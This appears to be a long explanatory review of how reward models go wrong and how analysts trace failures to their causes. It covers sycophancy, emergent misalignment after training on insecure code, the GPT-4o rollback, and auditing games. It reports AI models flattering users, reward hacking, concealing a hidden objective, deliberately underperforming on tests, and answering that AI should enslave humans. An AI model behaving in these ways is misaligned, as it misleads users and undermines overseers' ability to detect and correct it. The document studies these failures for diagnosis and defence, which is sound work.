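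### Limits of the method

Every step after the scoring depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Revel and colleagues checked them by having two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label 1% of the dataset. The models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On tone and eloquence, some of the labels were uncorrelated. The smaller models may be worse at the task. But tone is the only feature for which the rewriting test found an effect, so that result depends on one of the least stable labels. An analyst should have people label a few hundred responses before trusting the result.

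Revel and colleagues chose the spoiler features by hand, after trying out prompts and reading examples. The regression can't hold constant features missing from their list, such as length. Some of the imprint of eloquence or helpfulness may therefore be a reward for length, and adding word count to the regression would help show how much. The sparse autoencoders described earlier can supply candidate features that an analyst would not have thought of.

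Using one model to check another can also be circular. If GPT-4 Turbo tends to label cheerful responses as helpful, a reward model that rewards cheerfulness will seem to have learned helpfulness, and a spoiler will be mistaken for a target. Human labels would avoid this circularity, but they contain errors too.

Revel and colleagues did not train a language model on either set of rewards, so they could not observe how the imprints affect a policy. Training could greatly amplify even a moderate imprint, as it can with sycophancy. With β at 0.1, the imprint of 0.77 for tone could multiply the odds of a positive tone over a neutral one by up to about 2,200. A policy also writes responses unlike any in HH-RLHF, and the imprints may not hold for those responses. To see what the reward for tone does, someone would have to train one policy on the original rewards and another on rewards with the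 effect of tone removed, then compare their responses.

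## Where reward models go wrong, and what they inherit from pretraining

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2023 reward model from the SEAL study and four newer ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. Most of the test questions had a known correct answer, so scoring a wrong answer higher was an error regardless of the analyst's values. All five models had biases, though not always the same ones.

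### Length, confidence, order and style

For the length test, Fein and colleagues generated three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model unaffected by padding should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. The 2023 model did no better than chance when choosing between the short correct answer and the wrong one, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models instead picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough to make a model prefer a wrong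 answer to a correct one.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by beginning some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The labels in HH-RLHF show a similar penalty for hedging.

The order of multiple-choice options affected the scores too, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. The 2023 model favoured the last option.

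Fein and colleagues tested whether a response scores higher when it reads like a particular language model's writing. For each response, they measured how much more probable it was under one model than under the rest of a panel of ten. The correlation between this measure and the reward had an average strength of about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. Some of this effect may reflect quality, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better answers.

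### Following a user's suggestion

The sycophancy test starts with questions for which the reward model scores the correct option above all the others. Fein and colleagues then added a suggested answer to the user's message and scored the options again. Ideally, the reward model would follow every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
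|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The first row shows why an analyst needs both columns. The 2023 model followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, so many of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses rather than knowledge that the suggestion overrode. The AllenAI model's 58% is more worrying, because that model almost never gave up a correct answer when the user endorsed it. Adding a neutral remark, such as "I found this one hard", would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to agreement.

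Fein and colleagues also divide the biases by whether a simple correction removes them. For the confidence bias, they average the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over blunt ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then remove the part of each response's activity along this direction before the model scores the response. The method substantially reduced the length and confidence biases, and it reduced the order bias in three of the five models.

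Deleting the direction for agreement did not fix sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. Agreement is often a good sign, since users are often right, and the reward model seems to represent the useful and harmful kinds together. Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to style in the same group as sycophancy, because style is mixed up with content.

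### Values that come from the base model

The two larger Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a score, and training the result on preference pairs. Whatever the language model learned in pretraining is still there when preference training starts.

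*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a simple way to look for what reward models inherit from pretraining. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

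Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the scores of 263 words from a list that psychologists had validated. Some of the words concern agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "capability"), and others concern communion, the forming of relationships ("friends", "love").

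For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. This suggests the models weren't simply favoring certain words, since a model that gave "love" a high score regardless of the question would also rank it highly as the worst thing ever.

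A second word list, covering five moral foundations, did less well on this check. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based ones did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those differences may reflect how readily the models reward certain words rather than what they value.

Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. There is no neutral model to compare them with, so the results can't establish which family departs from human preferences.

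### Tracing the difference to its source

Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They measured the probability that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to each word as an answer. The pattern, including the reversal, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary, using this score for each token:

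score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, the score is 0.35 × 0.92, or about 0.32. The first factor keeps the score low for tokens that both models are very unlikely to produce. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log difference of 6.9, but its score is practically zero. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark. When Christian and colleagues compared other sizes of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings.

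The best evidence comes from reward models trained for the study on Llama and Gemma bases, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training on 77,000 preference pairs. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Models built on Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both other families even with that much data.

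Two published reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its leanings too.

Only the base model changed between runs, so this experiment supports a causal claim, unlike SEAL's comparison of two separately released models. It doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in data, size and much else. It also covers only short answers, although the 2025 paper found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

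An analyst who finds an unwanted value in a reward model should check the base model before relabelling preference pairs. The base model can also influence the policy through the training penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model that has its own biases.

### Stereotypes, norms and safety

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) looked for preferences that most people would call undesirable, whereas a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't an error by most standards. They converted existing tests of language models into pairs that a reward model can score. From a safety dataset, they paired a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt. From a set of short stories, they paired an action that follows a social norm with one that breaks it. For stereotypes, they paired a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text.

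Their first version tested five older reward models and two chat models used as substitutes. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 71% on safety, 39% to 70% on social norms and 49% to 67% on ethical judgements, where guessing would give 50%. Mixtral, one of the chat models, scored highest on safety and lowest on social norms.

The reward model that scored 14% was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. The project uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm, so a score this far below chance may mean that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested only the helpfulness model. If so, it would have scored the unsafe response higher because that response did what the user asked.

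Ghazaryan and Dönmez later revised the paper and retitled it *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The five stronger reward models in the new version chose the action that follows the norm 88% to 95% of the time, so the earlier failures on norms say little about current models. Stereotypes were a different matter. The table converts their results for one model, Skywork-8B, into percentages:

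| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks almost perfectly neutral because opposite biases cancel out. Skywork-8B was typical. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

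Another reward model, ArmoRM-8B, favoured the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of pairs, yet showed no overall preference for male or female pronouns on a second test based on occupations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez present this as a disagreement between two measures of the same bias, but the results may be compatible. A model could consistently favour stereotypes without preferring either pronoun overall if it scored "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers.

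The wording of the prompt can also change how a reward model ranks sentences. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, apparently penalizing stereotypes more than irrelevance. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the figure fell to about 13%.

These datasets are in English and reflect the norms of the people who wrote them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting them to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

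### A reward for sycophancy under a constitution that forbids it

Written principles don't necessarily keep such preferences out of the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scored responses on each criterion and also ranked them, guided by the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced the rankings. Because this sum is the reward, its weights specify what is rewarded, which a feature imprint only estimates for an opaque reward model.

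To distinguish sycophancy from sincere agreement, the grader compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance differed.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative when OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B supplied the rankings, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and positive for Gemma 3 12B. With Gemma's rankings, more sycophantic responses earned a higher reward, other criteria being equal.

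All three models used the same constitution, so the difference must come from the models. But each model wrote the responses it scored and ranked. Gemma may favour agreement when it judges, or its sycophantic responses may have had some other appealing quality that the criteria missed. Having all three models rank the same responses would distinguish between these explanations.

### Finding errors that nobody listed

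Most of the tests so far look for errors that researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains a language model to propose its own explanations. The model reads two responses and describes in plain words what the higher-scoring one does that might have earned the extra reward.

Counterfactual edits then test each explanation. Suppose the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that repeat the user's circumstances. A second language model adds such a passage to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. He and colleagues then trained the explainer further with DPO, using explanations that had passed and ones that had failed.

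On new pairs, the best version of the explainer passed both tests 48%, 41% and 45% of the time for three different reward models. GPT-4o, without special training, passed both 36%, 35% and 38% of the time. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. A correct explanation can still fail, since a clumsy edit can lower a score by itself. Explanations can also pass by luck, so it would help to know how often edits with no particular purpose pass.

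From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues derived six habits that might raise the reward without improving the answer: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, widening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that hedging lowers the score. One possible explanation is that "I'm not entirely sure" suggests ignorance, while "roughly 80–90% confidence" sounds like expertise even when nobody has calculated it. However, the two studies used different reward models, which could also account for the difference.

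Sometimes an analyst has the trained policy but not the reward model used to train it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the policy's behaviour a reward that would explain it, but many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the possibilities by concentrating on the pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally.

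Patel and colleagues collected responses from a language model before and after training to make it less toxic, and treated the later response in each pair as the preferred one. Their method fits a reward to all the pairs, then adds a correction that is fitted only to the failures and requires a wider gap between the two responses' rewards. If ordinary pairs need a gap of 1 and failures need a gap of 2, a failure with a gap of 0.5 falls short by 1.5 instead of 0.5, so it has more influence on the result. They report that training a model on the recovered reward reduced toxicity more than training on rewards from standard methods, and nearly as much as training on the true reward.

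They also prove that the extra demands shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the remaining rewards can't on average be further from the truth. Suppose a feature's true weight is 2 and the data allow anything from 0 to 10. If a misleading pair requires a weight of at least 5, the range is half as wide, but the average distance from the truth rises from 3.4 to 5.5. The less toxic model will sometimes produce such a pair by writing the more toxic of two responses, and the method would treat that pair as especially informative. SEAL's results raise the same concern, since label noise could account for many of the pairs its reward model resisted. An analyst should read a sample of the failures before giving them extra weight.

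### How a small error grows

All these errors matter more once a policy is trained on the reward. As in the earlier sycophancy example, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / β), so a lower β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of response. Ordinary ones make up 90% and have a quality of 0, and good ones make up 9.9% and have a quality of 0.5. The reward model scores both correctly. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model, perhaps by inventing impressive statistics. Their true quality is −1, but it scores them as 1.

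| Training | Good | Flawed | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.5 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.2 | 53% | 6.6% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.1 | 39% | 59% | 0.78 | −0.39 |

Moderate training improves the model because it raises the probability of good responses more than that of flawed ones. Stronger training ruins the model while the average reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who watches only the reward will not notice it.

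The flaw would also barely lower the reward model's score on a benchmark. If the benchmark's pairs come from the original model, about two in 1,000 contain exactly one flawed response. Among pairs whose responses differ in quality, the reward model would rank about 99% correctly. A noisier reward model with 90% accuracy and no such flaw could produce a better policy, because training searches for the responses that a reward model overrates most. Benchmark accuracy only measures how often it ranks existing pairs correctly.

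Benchmarks can also fail to measure the property that matters. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, norms and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of the gender bias in the occupation test. The ten models that Christian and colleagues studied were all among the top performers on RewardBench, yet they differed in the values they rewarded.

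The same reward model can work better with one policy than with another, which a score for the reward model alone can't capture. Fein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy come from the same base model, and suggest that a shared style may be part of the reason.

Few of these studies trained a policy, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Gaebler and colleagues trained policies by fine-tuning them on the highest-scoring responses from a fixed pool, which limits how far the policies can exploit the reward model's flaws. They warn that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking. Even in their experiments, some sycophancy survived a heavy penalty, partly because the grader sometimes gave a more sycophantic response a lower sycophancy score. An analyst can detect over-optimisation by saving the policy at several points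 in training and having people compare its responses without seeing the rewards. If the reward keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the newer responses, the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

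## Testing which cause produced a failure

Calling a failure sycophancy describes what the model did but doesn't explain it. For example, the label doesn't explain why the model praised a business plan that loses money on every sale, when the user had already quit their job. To find out why, an analyst has to look for something that would differ depending on which possible cause is the real one.

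The analyst should first check that the model knows the plan is bad, by asking in a new conversation whether each sale makes or loses money. If the model gets this wrong, the praise may be a mistake in arithmetic. If it gets it right, there are at least six possible causes:

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue in the prompt | Praise falls when the analyst removes the cue, such as the resignation | Praise is as common without the cue |
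| A contradictory specification | No reply can be as supportive and as frank as the rules require | Careful reviewers write a reply that follows every rule |
| Inheritance from pretraining | The pretrained model already favours praise | The pretrained model favours criticism |
| Wrong labels | Praise beat criticism in preference pairs about bad plans | Correcting those labels and retraining changes nothing |
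| A misgeneralising reward model | The labels favour criticism of bad plans, but the reward model scores praise higher | The reward model scores criticism higher |
| Over-optimisation | Praise becomes common late in training, while the reward keeps rising | Praise is as common after light training as after heavy training |

A reward model misgeneralises when it applies a pattern from its training pairs to cases where the pattern doesn't hold. For example, it might reward enthusiasm about a bad plan because the preferred replies to good plans in its training pairs were enthusiastic.

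If the developer has kept the reward model, the analyst can use it to score a flattering reply and a frank one. If the frank reply scores higher, wrong labels and misgeneralisation are both unlikely causes. If the flattering reply scores higher, either could be the cause, and the analyst has to read the labels on similar pairs to tell them apart. Over-optimisation can make either problem worse.

### Changing one element of the prompt

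The easiest experiment changes one element of the prompt and keeps everything else the same. Suppose an analyst collects 300 bad plans and writes two versions of the request for each, one in which the user has resigned and one in which they still have their job. The model praises 120 plans in both versions and another 120 in neither. It praises 45 only when the user has resigned, and 15 only when the user still has their job.

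McNemar's test uses just the pairs in which the model's verdict changed:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 15 about once in 10,000. The test ignores the other 240 plans because they provide no evidence that the resignation matters. Random variation between replies would change about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other.

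In this example, the resignation raises the rate of praise from 45% to 55%. It contributes to the failure, but the model praises nearly half of the bad plans without it, so there must be another cause. The analyst could next attribute the plan to a stranger, or remove a line in the system prompt that tells the model to be encouraging. These experiments establish which parts of the prompt affect the reply, but not why training left the model sensitive to them.

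An edit can also change more than the analyst intended. "I've quit my job" suggests that the user is committed, but it may also suggest that the decision is final and criticism would come too late. A third version, in which the user can still withdraw their resignation, would help separate these effects.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it praised the plan, or reading the reasoning it wrote before replying, would take even less effort but may not reveal the cause, because a model can give plausible reasons that leave out whatever changed its answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such omissions. They tested seven models on choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university.

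For each task, a language model reads 30 cases and proposes factors that might influence the decision. For each factor, it then writes two versions of many cases, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes it. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors, checks whether decisions differ between the two versions. Where the decision changed, another model reads the reasoning and records whether it cites the factor as a reason.

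Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one application.

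In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, usually without citing gender or race. Most of these effects were 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found factors that earlier researchers had not tested. For example, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as uncited if the model gives it as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed decisions, so the model may sometimes cite an "uncited" factor. About a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a stricter test. The intervals may not account for the pairing of the cases, but the smallest effects should still be treated with caution. The method detects only that a factor affects the model's decisions, so a person would also have to decide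 whether each factor is unfair.

A test with known answers supports the method. Arcuschin and colleagues put 20 biases, each in both directions, into a model's instructions and told the model either to hide each bias or to state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. The six misses occurred when the model discussed related financial terms for legitimate reasons, which the search counted as stating the bias.

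Training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. On the loan task, QwQ-32B showed as many uncited biases as a related model without this training, although the biases were different. An analyst can still use a model's explanation to form hypotheses. If the explanation cites the user's market research as the reason for praising the business plan, the analyst can delete the research and check whether the model still praises the plan.

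### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training. Running the same test on several checkpoints shows when a failure appeared. Suppose an analyst gets these results from 200 bad plans:

| Checkpoint | Praises the plan |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 25% |
| Early in training on the reward | 32% |
| At the end of training on the reward | 70% |

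Most of the increase came late in training on the reward, which points to over-optimisation. The smaller increase from 25% to 32% could be due to chance. The developer could test for over-optimisation directly by repeating the last stage with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. Praise should become much rarer if the policy learned to flatter only under heavy optimisation, but remain common if the reward model gives flattery a large bonus.

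The pretrained model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so the analyst could present the plan inside a document, such as a magazine column that reviews new businesses. The analyst then has to give the later checkpoints the same document, since the format may itself affect how often they praise the plan.

Comparing checkpoints can identify the stage at which a behaviour appeared, but each stage usually changes many things at once. The comparison also can't rule out that earlier stages contributed. For example, pretraining might give a model the ability to imitate a flatterer, and later training might make it do so by default.

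### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model praised almost any idea a user proposed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

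The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings favoured agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

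An invented calculation shows how a new reward could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 points below a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.6 points above. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply still wins by 0.04 points:

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04

If their share rises to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.04. Neither signal has changed, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

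Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations gave satisfactory results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it, although the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

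The A/B test was a poor check on this failure. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting good ratings. If people give more thumbs-ups to flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

OpenAI had evaluated the changes individually and thought each was beneficial. But the evaluations didn't include a test for sycophancy, so they couldn't show whether any of the changes increased it.

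The rollback restored more balanced behaviour, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it can't show which change was responsible. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it blamed the combination of changes but called this an "early assessment". Neither account reports a training run in which OpenAI left out one change and kept the others. With three changes, testing every combination would take eight versions of the model, including one with none and one with all three. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that preference labels can reward agreement, but the company has not published a test that would confirm it.

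### Removing or relabelling data and retraining

Retraining a model without the data suspected of causing a failure is expensive, but it tests the suspected cause directly. The comparison needs a control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. Otherwise, a fall in the failure rate might come from less data or from ordinary variation between training runs.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this approach on a fault that nobody had planted. The study used a model's internal activity to group unusual behaviours and trace them to individual training examples. In OLMo 2, an open model, it found "distractor-triggered compliance", in which distracting material leads the model to comply with harmful requests. The behaviour came from contaminated data used for direct preference optimisation. The researchers then tried three interventions:

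| Change to the preference data | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspect pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove everything contributed by problematic source models | 85% |

These results confirm that the data contributed to the failure. Reversing the labels is a stronger intervention than removing the pairs because it also teaches the opposite preference, so it gives a less direct estimate of the harm the original labels did. Removing the suspect pairs left 37% of the behaviour, so the search may have missed some pairs or there may have been a second cause.

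Retraining can also distinguish wrong labels from a misgeneralising reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a known formula to determine every label, so none was wrong. The formula weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on datasets in which these two qualities were increasingly correlated, then tested the models on pairs in which the qualities tended to conflict.

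Accuracy on the conflicting pairs was 64.5% with no correlation in the training data and 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data fell much less, from 69.3% to 67.6%. Relabelling could not improve this reward model, but adding pairs that break the correlation should. For the business plan, an analyst could add pairs in which a gloomy but accurate reply beats an enthusiastic but misleading one. If praise for bad plans then falls with every existing label unchanged, the original data had too few counterexamples.

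Reading the training data isn't always enough to identify examples that may have caused a failure. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They had it generate sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject these sequences, so developers should record which model wrote each example. In OLMo 2, removing data by source was also the most effective of the three interventions.

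### When a narrow fault spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An analyst investigating why a model flatters users about their business plans can therefore miss the cause by searching only for training examples about business.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that first revealed the effect in 2025, and several later ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't warn of it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding. The original GPT-4o gave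 none. The later GPT-4.1, given the same training, gave them about 50% of the time. The researchers chose these questions to test for misalignment, so the percentages don't estimate how often such answers would occur in ordinary use.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment seen without that request. They suggest that models learn from the apparent intent behind the code, which looks malicious if the user asked for a safe program but not if a teacher asked for insecure code.

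Stopping training early wouldn't reliably avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, its tendency to give misaligned answers began to diverge from that of a model trained on secure code. Its ability to write insecure code had diverged earlier and kept improving afterwards, so stopping before the misalignment appeared would have meant losing some of that ability.

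*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also occurred in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though the model received only a score and had no bad answers to imitate.

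The evidence that more natural training causes broad misalignment is weaker. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to general malice. Most datasets that produce the full effect contain text written by language models, so it is uncertain how often a few bad examples in an ordinary dataset would cause it.

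Later training can also hide the damage. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful data with other data, or followed it with harmless training. The resulting models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful data. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as code. An analyst who suspects a particular dataset should therefore write some test prompts in its format.

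### Examining and altering internal activations

A language model represents a prompt as lists of numbers, called activations, that change from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues used these activations to study what the different kinds of bad training had in common.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool described earlier for analysing preference data, to divide the activations into 2.1 million features, then selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, a technique known as steering, to see whether it produced misaligned answers. Ten features had strong effects. Adding the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the harmful models behave better.

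If a feature accompanied the misalignment without causing it, strengthening or weakening it shouldn't change the answers. But a large enough change can make any model behave strangely, so Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

Two later papers suggest that pretraining supplies these features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. The researchers then searched one million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Such documents are a plausible source of the features, but confirming this would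 require pretraining a model without them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct intervention on a small set of activation directions. These directions were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training and existed before any of it. Removing them throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

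The same study also removed the directions from the updates to the model's weights, but misalignment stayed at 26.6%. An analyst who had run only this test might have wrongly concluded that the directions were irrelevant. An intervention can fail because the suspected cause is not responsible or because the researcher intervened in the wrong place.

Pretraining and harmful fine-tuning both seem necessary for emergent misalignment. The persona features learned in pretraining have little influence before the fine-tuning, whose effects would not spread to other behavior without them. Developers can ask which of the two would be easier to change, but it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause.

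If an analyst found that suppressing a feature stopped the model from praising bad business plans, this would show how the model produces the praise. To find out whether wrong labels, a faulty reward model or over-optimisation had made the feature so active, the analyst would still need to compare checkpoints and change the data.

### How well audits work when the answer is known

In real cases nobody knows the true cause of a failure, so it's hard to tell how reliable these methods are. Researchers therefore train models with known faults and ask auditors to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to conceal this.

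*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game discovered the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) adds that the fourth failed even though teams spent tens of hours on the task. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The experiment is also hard to repeat because people can't investigate the same model again once they know its secret. In another game, the auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and they classified only one of five models correctly.

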